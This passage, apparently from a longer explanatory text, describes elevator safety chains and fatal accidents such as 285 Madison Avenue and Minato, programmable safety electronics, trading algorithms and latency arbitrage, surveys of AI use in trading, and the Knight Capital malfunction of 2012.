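Delays can also matter more to people who cannot use the stairs. Destination control is harder for anyone who moves slowly, because they have to reach a particular car before its doors close. Barney says that the dispatcher must allow time to walk from the panel to the car, but an allowance that suits most office workers may be too short for someone with a walking frame. According to Wikipedia's *Destination dispatch*, key cards can make the system hold the doors longer for disabled users. The cards can also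 give favored users the nearest car and a direct ride, which makes everyone else wait longer.

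## The elevator's safety chain and the accidents that happen despite it

A dispatcher can't normally send a car off with its doors open, because the motor can turn only when current flows through a series of contacts on the doors and at other places where a fault would be dangerous. One open contact anywhere in this safety chain stops the car.

### What holds the car

Most elevators in tall buildings hang on steel ropes that run over a motor-driven wheel to a counterweight. The counterweight usually weighs as much as the car plus about half its maximum load, so the motor only has to move the difference in weight between the two sides. A car carrying one or two people is therefore lighter than its counterweight and rises if nothing holds it.

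The brake holds the elevator car in place. Japan's Consumer Safety Investigation Commission (2016) describes a common design in its summary report on a Tokyo elevator accident. Springs clamp the brake onto a drum, and an electromagnet has to pull the brake open before the car can move. The design is fail-safe against a loss of power because a blackout or a broken wire lets the springs close the brake.

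| Device | What sets it off | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Door contacts | An open door, on the car or at any floor | Break the chain |
| Overspeed governor | A car going well above its normal speed | Breaks the chain, then triggers the safety gear |
| Safety gear | The governor | Clamps the car to its guide rails |
| Final limit switches | A car that has passed the top or bottom floor | Break the chain |
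| Protection against unintended movement | A car leaving a floor with its doors open | Stops the car, often with a second brake |

The safety gear dates from 1853, according to Elevator World's *Lifts in the New Millennium* (2022), which makes it older than the electric elevator. In its traditional form, it stops only a car that is going down, but the car went up in both of the fatal accidents described below.

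### One open door, step by step

Suppose a car is traveling down from floor 9 when somebody forces open the landing door on floor 5.

1. The contact on that door separates. All the contacts are in series, so current stops flowing through the whole chain.
2. The chain's current was holding closed the relays (electrically operated switches) that feed the motor and the brake's magnet. Without it, they spring open.
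3. The motor loses power, the magnet releases, and the springs clamp the brake onto the drum.
4. The car stops, probably between floors, and stays there until the door is closed again.

Even if the dispatcher still has three calls assigned to this car and keeps repeating its command, the motor and the magnet will get no current. The program cannot carry current across an open contact, which would take a wire around the contact.

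Some movement with open doors is normal. When people get out, the ropes shorten slightly and the car rises, so the controller has to bring it level again. According to *Elevator Door Lock Monitoring & Energy Code Compliance* (Singh and Franklin, 2020), New York's building code allows this and also lets a mechanic move a car with open doors in inspection mode.

A door contact also can't detect whether something is caught in the closed door. Osaka Prefecture's elevator accident notifications for fiscal 2024 include a case in which a car went down with a cart's cord caught in its doors. The cart rose, then fell and bruised a person aged 65 or over.

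### 285 Madison Avenue

On December 14, 2011, mechanics from Transel Elevator were working at 285 Madison Avenue in New York, a 27-story office tower built in 1926. They were there to reduce the speed of some of its 13 elevators, according to Claims Journal's *Safety Device Was Disabled on New York City Elevator* (2012). City investigators linked the work on elevator 9 to a test the law requires every five years.

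To work on the roof of a car, mechanics stop it between floors and climb on through an open landing door. But an open door breaks the safety chain, so the car won't move. Mechanics get around this with a jumper, a wire that connects two points on the control panel so that current bypasses the door contacts. *DOI and DOB Issue Findings in Investigation of Fatal Elevator Incident* (New York City Department of Investigation and Department of Buildings, 2012) describes the practice as commonplace and acceptable, as long as mechanics remove the wire before returning the elevator to service.

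One of the mechanics bypassed the circuit on elevator 9 about half an hour before the accident. At 9:56 a.m., two passengers had just got in at the lobby and pressed buttons for higher floors. Suzanne Hart, a 41-year-old advertising executive, was stepping in after them when the car accelerated upward with its doors open. It trapped her against the wall of the shaft and got stuck between the first and second floors. She died at the scene.

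Over two months, investigators tested the controller, motor, brake, cables and door interlocks, watched video from the lobby and the twelfth floor, interviewed the workers and re-created the accident with a consulting firm. According to ABC7 New York's *Safety device disabled in elevator accident*, the forensic examination indicated that the elevator was set to "automatic" with its safety circuit bypassed. The investigators did not believe a program failure, brake failure, power surge or faulty wiring played any role.

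The mechanic first said he had no idea why the car had moved. On January 19, 2012, he testified under oath that he had used a jumper that morning but had removed it, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Manhattan Elevator Fatality Triggers Suspension* (2012). He insisted that the wire had never left his hand, and he gave investigators the one he said he had used. Claims Journal reports that this wire did not appear to have been used as a jumper, and that investigators found other suitable wire under the metal floor next to the control panel. This evidence is circumstantial, and the city wrote only that the circuit was "apparently bypassed."

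If that is right, the control program worked normally, because passengers had asked to go up and the bypassed circuit gave the same signal as closed doors. The other protections could hardly have helped, because the car was far from the top of the shaft and had traveled less than one floor.

The workers had also failed to put caution tape across the door or to ask the Department of Buildings to inspect the elevator before passengers used it again. The department suspended the license of Transel's owner. It cited the company for 23 violations, with a minimum penalty of $117,000, and the building's owner for 11.

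Inspectors then checked 658 elevators in 169 buildings over three weeks and found nothing like the fatal condition. Transel serviced 370 of these elevators and received 71 of the 135 violations, or about 19 per hundred elevators, while the other companies received about 22 per hundred. The inspections therefore provided no evidence that Transel's elevators were generally in worse condition. They were also unlikely to find a jumper, because one may be in place for only a few minutes.

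A similar accident happened on Christmas Day 2010, when an elevator in a Brooklyn hospital dragged a woman up eight floors and crushed her arm and leg. Prosecutors said somebody had disabled the door protection there too, and they charged a repairman, who pleaded not guilty and called it a terrible accident.

### A check on the door contacts

In 2014 New York adopted a rule requiring owners to fit elevators with door-lock monitoring by January 1, 2020. Community Associations Institute's *Elevator safety deadline looms for condos and co-ops in New York City* traces the rule to a fatal accident in 2011. About 44,000 elevators needed the monitoring.

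The monitoring system checks that the door contact is open when a car stands at a floor with its door fully open. If current is still passing through the contact, either it is faulty or somebody has bridged it, and the system keeps the door from closing under power. The system also measures the car door's position separately and blocks automatic operation while that door is open, whatever state the contacts are in. This should have kept elevator 9 in the lobby.

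The check runs through the elevator's controller, and newer elevators needed little more than a software update to add it. New York therefore used software to protect a wired circuit from unsafe changes by mechanics. Mechanics can still move a car with the doors open, but only in inspection mode, when the car does not answer passengers' calls.

### A brake that did not hold

On the evening of June 3, 2006, a 16-year-old student rode from the first to the twelfth floor of a public housing tower in Minato, Tokyo. As he got out, the car rose with its doors open and trapped him between its floor and the top of the door frame. Rescuers freed him after about 50 minutes, but he died in hospital.

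Four days later, Japan's transport ministry (2006) ordered emergency checks on Schindler elevators and looked for others with the same drive, controller and door protection, so officials were still considering several possible causes. The Japan Times' *Elevator firm raided over deadly lift malfunction* (2006) reported that more than 7,000 Schindler elevators were to be checked. The cause turned out to be an abnormality in the braking system, according to The Japan Times' *Ex-elevator company executive acquitted, three others given suspended sentences* (2015).

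The safety chain cannot stop the car if the brake fails. Its contacts can all open and cut power to the motor, but the counterweight will still pull a lightly loaded car upward.

The elevator's maintenance had passed from the manufacturer to an independent company, SEC Elevator. Schindler executives said that SEC neither asked for nor received a maintenance manual (The Japan Times, 2006). An official of the manufacturers' association argued that independent firms avoid asking because it would reveal their lack of expertise, while a critic of the manufacturers said that manufacturers want to keep maintenance within their own groups because it is profitable. In its 2009 summary report, the transport ministry's elevator accident committee criticized the record-keeping because the only maintenance materials the company had were those that had been seized.

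In 2015 the Tokyo District Court gave suspended prison sentences to three officials of the maintenance company. It acquitted the Schindler executive in charge of maintenance, who had checked the elevator in November 2004, because there was no objective evidence that the fault existed by then.

New York has a rule on brakes too. In some older brakes, a single plunger releases both arms, so one jammed part can keep the whole brake open. Owners have until January 1, 2027, to replace these brakes with a two-plunger design or install protection against unintended movement.

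### Has software been to blame?

None of these investigations blamed controller software. The closest case is a much smaller accident listed in Osaka Prefecture's elevator accident notifications for fiscal 2013. On June 1, 2013, an elevator in a shop failed to slow down as it travelled from the third floor to the first. It passed the first floor, and the final limit switch applied the brake too late. The car should have landed on a spring buffer, but the buffer was too low, so the car's guide hit the end of the rail instead. One passenger sprained their neck and back.

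The owner had technicians raise the buffer, add a backup circuit that slows the car if the normal one doesn't, and add another to make sure that the limit switch cuts the power. These changes show that ordinary motion control had failed and that the limit switch and the buffer, which should have made the failure harmless, were inadequate. It is unclear from the notification whether the failure to slow began in a program, a sensor or a relay.

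### How many people are hurt

The most quoted American figures, about 30 deaths and 17,000 serious injuries a year, come from McCann and Zaleski (2006), *Deaths and Injuries Involving Elevators and Escalators*. They include escalators, which accounted for 7,300 of the injuries, and the injury estimate dates from 1994. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lists the report in its catalog under CPWR, a research institute of the American construction unions, and marks it as superseded. CPWR published newer figures in Dong, Wang and Katz (2018), *Deaths and Injuries Involving Elevators or Escalators in Construction*.

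| Source | Who or what it counts | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCann and Zaleski | Deaths of people working on or near elevators | 1992–2003 | 14 a year |
| McCann and Zaleski | Deaths of elevator passengers at work | 1992–2003 | 6 a year |
| McCann and Zaleski | Deaths of other elevator passengers | 1997–2006 | 6 a year |
| McCann and Zaleski | Elevator injuries needing hospital care | 1994 | 9,800, or 0.015 per elevator |
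| Dong and colleagues | Worker deaths, including hoists and aerial lifts | 2011–2016 | 286, or 48 a year |
| Dong and colleagues | Hospital-treated injuries, including escalators | 2017 | 24,890, or 7.7 per 100,000 people |
| Claims Journal | Reported elevator accidents in New York City | 2010 | 53 among more than 60,000 elevators |

The newer count of 48 worker deaths a year includes other kinds of lifting equipment, so the rise from 20 a year (the first two rows) does not show that elevators became more dangerous. Dong and colleagues give no new figure for passenger deaths, so the old estimate of 12 a year, or around 0.004 per 100,000 Americans, is still the best available from these reports. The rate for elevator installers and repairers in construction was 14.9 per 100,000 full-time workers, thousands of times higher. Mechanics spend their working days in and around shafts, often with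 some of the protections out of action.

Falls caused about half the deaths among people working on or near elevators. Of the 68 passengers who died at work between 1992 and 2003, 18 fell after walking through a door that had opened onto an empty shaft. The safety chain can't prevent these falls because it only stops the car, which is somewhere else. Only the mechanical lock on the landing door protects against them.

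The rates depend heavily on what counts as an accident. New York's 53 accidents in 2010 come to about one for every 1,100 elevators, while a national estimate from 1994, based on hospital data, was one injury for every 67 elevators. Hospital counts may include injuries that nobody reports to the Department of Buildings, such as those from tripping over the edge of a car.

Rates per trip are even less certain. The Real Deal, a New York property magazine, reports that incidents in the city fell from 105 in 2007 to 42 in 2018, and quotes a city official's rough estimate of a billion elevator trips a year. Those figures give a 2018 rate of one incident per 24 million trips. Singh and Franklin, from the same department, estimate 45 million trips a day, which gives one per 390 million or so. Both rates are very low, but they differ by a factor of about 16.

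### From wires to processors

In a wired chain, the door contact physically interrupts the current. Manufacturers have begun to replace this with programmable safety electronics, which Raja and Ng describe in *PESSRA in Lifts and Escalators*. In these systems, a sensor sends a signal to a processor, which determines whether to cut the power. European elevator standards have allowed such electronics since 2005.

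These systems are separate from the dispatcher, so they can still act as an independent check, but they now depend on software too. Standards therefore grade each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), a measure of how rarely it may fail. For a function that has to act less than once a year, SIL 1 allows one failure in every 10 to 100 times it is needed, SIL 2 one in every 100 to 1,000, and SIL 3 one in every 1,000 to 10,000. SIL 3 is the strictest level used in elevators.

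Raja and Ng show how engineers can choose a level. Suppose that a car moves out of control once in five years, and that one such event in a hundred kills somebody. The risk is then

0.2 × 0.01 = 2 × 10^-3 deaths a year

If the tolerable risk is 10^-5, the safety function may fail on at most 10^-5 / (2 × 10^-3) of demands, or one in 200, which falls within SIL 2. Manufacturers don't normally make this calculation for elevators, because an international standard already assigns levels to 51 safety functions. The standard also defines 18 safe states, such as removing power from the motor.

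Programmable systems can test themselves and record when faults occur. Their devices share a data connection, so a mechanic can't bypass one with a piece of wire and would have to use the software instead. That would make an accident like the one at Madison Avenue harder to cause, particularly if the software ended every bypass automatically.

But the electronics are proprietary, which gives the manufacturer an advantage over independent maintenance companies. Lacking a manual, as happened in Minato, would be an even bigger problem with equipment whose workings nobody can see.

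### Two channels, one cause

Tijmen Molema, who certifies elevator electronics at the Dutch inspection body Liftinstituut, criticizes the European rules in *Why PESSRAL is not PESS*. The general standard for safety electronics, IEC 61508, is more than 500 pages long, while the elevator standard condenses the subject into 11. For the highest safety level, the elevator standard requires two channels, so that if one fails the other can still stop the car. According to Molema, it does not require the channels to differ or the manufacturer to calculate how often both will fail.

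Suppose that each channel has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a given hour. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is

10^-9 × 10^-9 = 10^-18

But two identical channels share weaknesses. Low supply voltage, high temperature or a design fault in the processor can disable both at once. If 5% of failures are of this common-cause kind, the chance becomes about

0.05 × 10^-9 = 5 × 10^-11

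That is 50 million times higher. The second channel makes the system only about 20 times safer than one channel, rather than a billion times safer.

Molema also objects that the elevator standard does not require periodic tests for faults that the electronics can't detect in themselves. In his example, these undetected faults matter less than shared causes of failure. If a failed channel went unnoticed for 20 years, or about 175,000 hours, the hourly chance of both channels failing independently would rise to about 3.5 × 10^-13, still less than a hundredth of the common-cause figure. Engineers gain more from building the channels differently, for example with different processors and separate power supplies, than from adding periodic tests.

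In his other, cruder example, two bad relays that each fail one time in ten would fail together one time in a hundred, even without a common cause. He says such a pair could still comply with the elevator standard, although a calculation would immediately show that it was unsafe.

Molema's paper makes at least one error, giving SIL 3 the range of failure rates that Raja and Ng list for SIL 4, but this does not affect his common-cause argument. He also points out that the rules do not specify whether elevator functions belong in the category for frequent or rare demands, although the permitted failure rates differ by a factor of 10,000. Raja and Ng put most elevator devices in the rare-demand category, while Molema says that most certifiers use the frequent-demand category.

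The 2020 edition of the European standard assigns a required level to each electric safety device. According to Elevator World's 2022 paper, a manufacturer claiming a level has to meet all the requirements that go with it, including redundancy for parts that often fail dangerously and an organization able to prevent mistakes in design and maintenance. If met, these requirements would restore much of what Molema found missing, but the paper reports that many manufacturers struggle with the redundancy rules, use failure rates with little scientific support, or leave out the analysis of how each part can fail.

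The same paper gives the example of a safety function that takes longer to react than the accident takes to happen. It will fail every time, however reliable its parts are, so failure rates would not reveal the problem. Adding more channels doesn't help if they all share the same design error.

Connecting the electronics to the internet adds another common cause of failure. As long as the safety program is stored in memory that can be written only once, at the factory, a remote connection can do little more than read data. Allowing remote updates saves manufacturers service visits, but one faulty update or one intruder could then affect thousands of elevators.

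### Who checks the elevator

A new programmable safety device needs a type examination before it goes on sale. The manufacturer submits circuit boards and a description of the software to an approved body, which tests the boards for resistance to vibration, shock and temperature and examines the code. The approved body may be an accredited outside laboratory, or the manufacturer itself if its quality system has official approval. Molema notes that experienced certifiers often ask for calculations that the elevator standard does not require. His employer sells such work, but he makes a fair point that the rules should not depend on a certifier's good habits.

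Once an elevator is installed, local rules govern its checks. In New York, owners must have a contract with an approved maintenance company, keep a log of repairs and trouble calls, and file annual test results. The New York City Department of Buildings' *Elevator Door Monitoring System Compliance Deadline* states that the annual filing must report missing or broken door monitoring.

The Real Deal reports that the state comptroller found 14,828 required inspections missing in 2015 and 2016, when the city relied heavily on contractors. The New York City Comptroller's *Follow-up Audit Report on the Department of Buildings' Elevator Inspections* found that the department had fully carried out only three of nine earlier recommendations. Yet reported incidents fell by more than half between 2007 and 2018. Either better equipment and maintenance mattered more than the missed inspections, or the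 department was learning of a smaller share of the accidents.

Inspectors can test a wired door contact by opening the door and seeing whether the car stops. They can run the same test on a programmable system, but one successful stop does not show that both channels are working. Molema considers periodic inspection of such systems almost impossible and wants manufacturers to specify a limited lifetime instead.

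Accident reporting varies widely. Osaka's notifications include bruised fingers and people briefly trapped by a power cut, and list the owner's remedy for each. Japan also has a standing panel that investigates serious elevator accidents to prevent others, not to assign blame. It published its report on a February 2025 accident in a Kobe commercial building in December 2025, whereas the consumer safety commission's report on the Minato accident came ten years after the death.

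Molema knew of no major failures of programmable safety systems when he wrote, but he knew of no guideline for reporting such failures and no worldwide collection of accidents by cause. He suggested that manufacturers may have tested their first systems with unusual care, that certifiers may have demanded more than the standard requires, or that too few such elevators may have been in use for a failure to have occurred.

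## How trading programs decide and place orders

Trading programs belong to competing firms and send orders to the same exchanges, whereas an elevator dispatcher controls every car in its group. Each exchange keeps an order book, which lists the orders that have not yet traded.

### The order book

This order book for one share has five lines, with invented figures:

| Shares wanted | Price | Shares for sale |
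|---|---|---|
| | $10.03 | 8,000 |
| | $10.02 | 5,000 |
| | $10.01 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | $9.99 | |
| 6,000 | $9.98 | |

The two lower lines are bids (orders to buy) and the three upper lines are offers (orders to sell). The spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer, here 2 cents. The mid-price, halfway between the two, is $10.00.

A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept. If the lowest asking price is $10.01, a limit order to buy 1,000 shares at $10.00 can't trade yet. It waits in the book as the new highest bid, and the spread narrows to 1 cent.

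A market order has no price limit and trades immediately. In the original book, a market order to buy 6,000 shares takes 3,000 at $10.01 and 3,000 at $10.02. The buyer pays an average of 1.5 cents per share above the mid-price, or $90 in all. The lowest offer is now $10.02, so the order has raised the mid-price by half a cent. Traders call a market liquid if they can trade large amounts quickly at little cost of this kind.

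### Splitting a large order

A pension fund that wants 600,000 shares would empty this book many times over. Its broker therefore gives the job to an execution program, which splits the fund's whole order (the parent order) into many smaller child orders. One common rule is to trade a fixed share of recent volume:

n = p × V

Here V is the total number of shares traded in the last minute, p is the chosen fraction and n is the number to buy in the next minute. If p is 10% and V is 50,000, the program buys 5,000 shares. At that pace the parent order takes two hours. If volume drops to 20,000 shares a minute, the program buys 2,000 a minute and the order takes longer.

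The program's own trades are part of the volume it measures. If everyone else keeps trading 50,000 shares a minute, V rises to 55,000 after the first purchase and the program then buys 5,500. Its purchases settle at about 5,556 shares a minute, which is 10% of the new total. This feedback is harmless at 10%, but at 50% the program would end up trading as much as the rest of the market.

The choice of p balances the price increase caused by buying quickly against the risk that the price will move for other reasons while the fund buys slowly. The formula also doesn't account for price, so a careful broker adds a limit, such as a maximum price. A program that sold futures during the crash of May 2010 used a fixed-share rule with no price limit.

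### Quoting on both sides

A market maker posts a bid and an offer at the same time. If it buys at $9.99 and sells at $10.01, it earns 2 cents a share. But it can't choose who trades with it, and if sellers outnumber buyers it accumulates shares whose price may fall.

In 2008 Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published a formula for this problem that many later models build on, including the one in *Performative Market Making* (2025):

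r = s − q × γ × σ² × (T − t)

Here s is the mid-price and q is the market maker's inventory in shares. The number γ measures its dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the price over an hour, and T − t is the number of hours left in the trading day. The program centers its quotes on the reservation price, r, instead of on the mid-price.

Suppose the price typically moves 5 cents in an hour, so σ² is 0.0025. Four hours remain, γ is 0.0001 and the program quotes 1 cent either side of r. With no inventory, it bids $9.99 and offers at $10.01. After it has bought 10,000 shares,

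r = 10.00 − 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0025 × 4 = $9.99

and the quotes move to $9.98 and $10.00. In the example book, its offer is now a cent lower than anyone else's, so the next buyer will trade with it. Its bid is a cent below the best, so sellers will go elsewhere first.

*Looking into informal currency markets as Limit Order Books* (2025) derives the 1-cent shift from the cost of risk. Its model sets the cost of the risk in holding q shares at ½ × γ × q² × σ² × (T − t), which is $50 for the 10,000 shares. Because q is squared, each additional share adds more to this cost than the one before. The next share would add 1 cent, so it is worth 1 cent less than the mid-price to this market maker.

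The formula is proportional control with a setpoint of zero shares. It has the same weakness as the proportional heating controller that left a room at 19 °C. If sellers keep arriving faster than buyers, the program needs some inventory to keep its quotes low, so its holdings settle above zero. A market maker can add a hard limit on inventory, and *Dealing with the Inventory Risk. A solution to the market making problem* (2011) works out the best quotes for that case.

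Real programs need other additions too. *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019) points out that the 2008 model leaves out fees, order sizes, an order's place in the queue and the smallest permitted price step. For example, with 2,500 shares in inventory, the formula gives an offer of $10.0075, which an exchange that trades in whole cents would reject. The model also values shares left at the end of the day at the mid-price, so the shift shrinks to a quarter of a cent with an hour to go, just when a firm that doesn't want to hold shares overnight should be trying hardest to sell.

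*Performative Market Making* adds that the inventory rule can itself move the price, even if the market maker isn't predicting where the price will go.

### Racing to a price that has moved

Inventory is only one of a market maker's worries. Its quotes can also go out of date. Suppose that good news arrives and buyers on another exchange are suddenly bidding $10.05 for the same share, while the 3,000 shares in the example book are still on offer at $10.01. An arbitrage program needs only a simple test:

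bid there − offer here > costs per share

If costs are 1 cent a share, the 4-cent gap passes the test. The program sends an order to buy the 3,000 shares here and another to sell them there, for a profit of $90. Meanwhile, the market maker's program sends a message to cancel its offer, and other arbitrage programs send orders too. The exchange handles these messages one at a time, so only the first to arrive succeeds. Arriving late costs little, because an arbitrage order usually carries an instruction to cancel it if it can't trade immediately.

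Economists call this latency arbitrage (latency means delay). The same races start when the price of a related asset changes. When the price of futures on the S&P 500 index changes in Chicago, for example, programs around the world rush to trade the funds and shares whose prices normally move with it. Because everyone sees the same information, the firm with the fastest equipment has the advantage. To gain speed, firms rent space next to the exchange's computers, send data by microwave and build trading rules directly into hardware.

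### Narrower spreads and faster prices

Trading costs fell as programs spread, but that doesn't prove programs lowered them, because firms may have preferred to use programs where trading was already cheap. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used a change at the New York Stock Exchange to separate cause from effect. Specialists on the trading floor had updated the published best bid and offer by hand. In early 2003 the exchange began to update them automatically, starting with some shares and adding others over the following months. Programs gained more from this than people did, because they could react to every update.

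The researchers could therefore compare shares that already had automatic quotes with shares that did not. Spreads narrowed, particularly for large companies, and market makers lost less to better-informed traders. Hendershott and colleagues conclude that algorithmic trading caused the improvement. Their design makes this convincing for big American companies in 2003, but trading programs were far slower then than those in today's races.

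Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, studied whether fast traders help prices reflect new information. They used Nasdaq records for 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009, in which the exchange had labeled 26 firms as high-frequency traders. They split each stock's price movements into permanent changes and temporary errors that soon reversed. High-frequency traders tended to buy before permanent rises and sell before permanent falls, and to trade against the errors. They did so even on the most volatile days.

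These helpful trades came from orders that executed immediately. The same firms' waiting orders tended to lose money to better-informed traders. The balance between the two kinds of order may have changed since. A research abstract from Imperial College London attributes 60–80% of price discovery to high-frequency traders, mostly through their limit orders, which the programs can update without a trade.

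Readers disagreed about the 2014 results. The CFA Institute's *ECB Report* (2013), written about an earlier version, counted them as part of the growing evidence that high-frequency trading is "broadly benign to positive", though not at all times. The brokerage Themis Trading (2013) dismissed the work as "based on incomplete and subjective data". The data did cover only one exchange, and labeling firms differently could have changed the results somewhat. But it is hard to see why mislabeling would make ordinary traders appear able to predict prices.

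A stronger objection is that the predictions extended only seconds ahead. A pension fund that plans to hold a share for ten years gains almost nothing if the price becomes accurate three seconds sooner. The trade that corrects the price may also cost another trader money. When the arbitrage program buys the 3,000 shares at $10.01, it helps move the price toward $10.05, which counts as price discovery, but it also takes up to 4 cents a share from the market maker. Market makers have to recover such losses from their other customers.

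### What the races cost investors

Researchers had trouble measuring these losses because ordinary market data omit failed orders and late cancellations, so they show only the winner of a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by using all the London Stock Exchange's message traffic for the 350 largest listed British companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. Two of the researchers worked for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which used its legal powers to obtain the data. The data contained 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

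Trading programs raced each other 537 times a day, or about once a minute, over the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the biggest companies. The winner most often beat the next program by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put it ahead.

| Measure | Result |
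|---|---|
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | 22% |
| Average value of winning a race | About £2 |
| Races that lost money, judged one second later | About 20% |
| Races won by the six most active firms | 82% |
| Cost to ordinary trades | 0.53 basis points, or 53p on £10,000 |
| Estimated cut in the cost of liquidity without races | 17% |

At £2 each, 537 races a day in each of 100 shares add up to about £27 million a year on this exchange. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the worldwide total for shares at about $5 billion a year, but they extrapolate from nine weeks of British data to markets with different rules and fees.

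The six most active firms sent about 80% of the successful orders in races but had posted only 42% of the quotes that those orders hit. Slower market makers, who can rarely cancel their quotes in time, posted most of the rest.

The paper opens by quoting the author Michael Lewis, who wrote that "the market is rigged", and Bill Harts, a lobbyist for high-frequency traders, who called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". At one race a minute, latency arbitrage is too common to be a myth. But its cost of 53p on a £10,000 trade is small compared with what investors saved when trading became electronic, and few private investors would notice it. It matters more to a fund that trades £10 billion a year, which would pay about £530,000.

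Defenders and critics of high-speed trading are partly talking about different periods. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading has made markets cheaper overall, but note that most of the decline in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms were replacing slow manual work. Saving another few millionths of a second does much less for anyone except the firm that wins the race to trade.

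Frequent batch auctions are a proposed way to remove the race while keeping the programs. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, then matches them all at a single price, so arriving a few microseconds earlier rarely matters. The 17% saving in the table assumes that such a change would end the races completely and that market makers would pass the whole benefit on to customers. Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable* reports that trading in these auctions grew in the European Union between 2022 and 2025, as did trading in closing auctions and directly with dealers, while continuous trading in public order books declined. Investors may have switched for reasons other than avoiding the race, such as hiding large orders.

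### How much of the trading is automatic

The official European figures for high-frequency trading are old and depend heavily on the method. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, studied 100 shares in nine countries in May 2013. It put high-frequency trading at between 24% and 43% of the value traded, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014). WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report* reports an ESMA study of the same size that put it at about 22% of the value traded but 60% of the orders. Fast programs constantly cancel and replace their quotes, so they account for a much larger share of orders than of trades.

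Both studies leave out slower programs, such as one that spreads a pension fund's order over a day. Algorithmic trading as a whole must therefore have had a larger share, but these figures don't show how much larger.

### Machine learning and language models

None of the three formulas requires machine learning, but a machine-learning forecast can supply one of their inputs. An execution program, for example, needs an estimate of how far its own orders will move the price. ESMA considered making this estimate one of the most promising uses of AI in trading, according to The TRADE's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders*. If the forecast feeds directly into an automated trading program, machine learning affects every order even though it doesn't choose the investment.

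Few firms reported using AI to trade when ESMA and national regulators surveyed them in the third quarter of 2025. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) lists 836 uses of AI, including 10 in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading. Nearly half were still in development or testing. Most uses involved office work such as drafting, summarizing and writing code. Firms described 5% of the uses as highly autonomous, with no person involved in the decisions.

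The figure of 13 uses out of 836 probably understates how much AI is used in trading. The survey counted uses rather than trades, and one program at a large firm can send millions of orders. A third of the 728 firms had ten employees or fewer, and more than two-fifths of the answers came from Portugal and Malta. Only eight came from the Netherlands, where several of Europe's biggest high-frequency traders are based. ESMA (2026) itself referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading when it issued guidance to supervisors in February 2026, but gave no figures.

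Newer evidence on AI agents comes from a British survey of 196 firms, which the Bank of England and the FCA published on October 26, 2026. ESMA defines AI agents as language models that can use outside tools, for example to run code or place trades. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 105 firms answered the full questionnaire, and 80% of these had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2% had given agents broad autonomy, which would be about two firms. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to take actions such as executing trades or starting payments.

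Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30% of the groups already used AI agents and another 25% were testing them. The uses included "some trading-related activities", which could mean anything from preparing an order for a trader to sending one.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This probably means that a language model may help an analyst research a share, while people or conventional programs still decide whether to buy it. It can't be a ban on automatic trading, since JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs have sold execution programs to clients for years.

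## When one firm's trading program malfunctions

On August 1, 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a New Jersey brokerage, kept trading for customers whose orders were already complete. In about 45 minutes, it left Knight with billions of dollars of shares that nobody had ordered. Getting rid of them cost the firm more than $460 million.

Most public knowledge of the failure comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight accepted the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying its findings. At the time of the failure, the firm handled around 10% of all trading in listed American shares.

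### Old code on the eighth server

The program was an order router that split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent these to the exchanges. Its code still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded for each customer and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

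Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting that determines which function the router runs. Reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code.

Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27 on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, because Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When the new program began on August 1, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth the same flag started Power Peg.

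The disaster would not have happened if any one of these mistakes had been avoided. The eighth server would probably have ignored the setting if the firm had used a new flag. Even with the reused flag, the server would probably have filled each order once, by an outdated method, and then stopped if the counter had still been in place.

### Why the orders did not stop

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 shares each. The numbers are invented, but the logic follows the SEC's account.

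| Child orders filled | Shares bought | Shares still to buy, with a working counter | Shares still to buy, as Power Peg treated the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0, so it stops | 1,000 |
| 11 | 1,100 | – | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | – | 1,000 |

After ten child orders, the customer would have all 1,000 shares. But Power Peg no longer received the count, so it would send an eleventh order based on the same information as the first. Similarly, heating with a setpoint of 21 °C never turns off if its thermometer is stuck at 19 °C.

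One part of Knight's order system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

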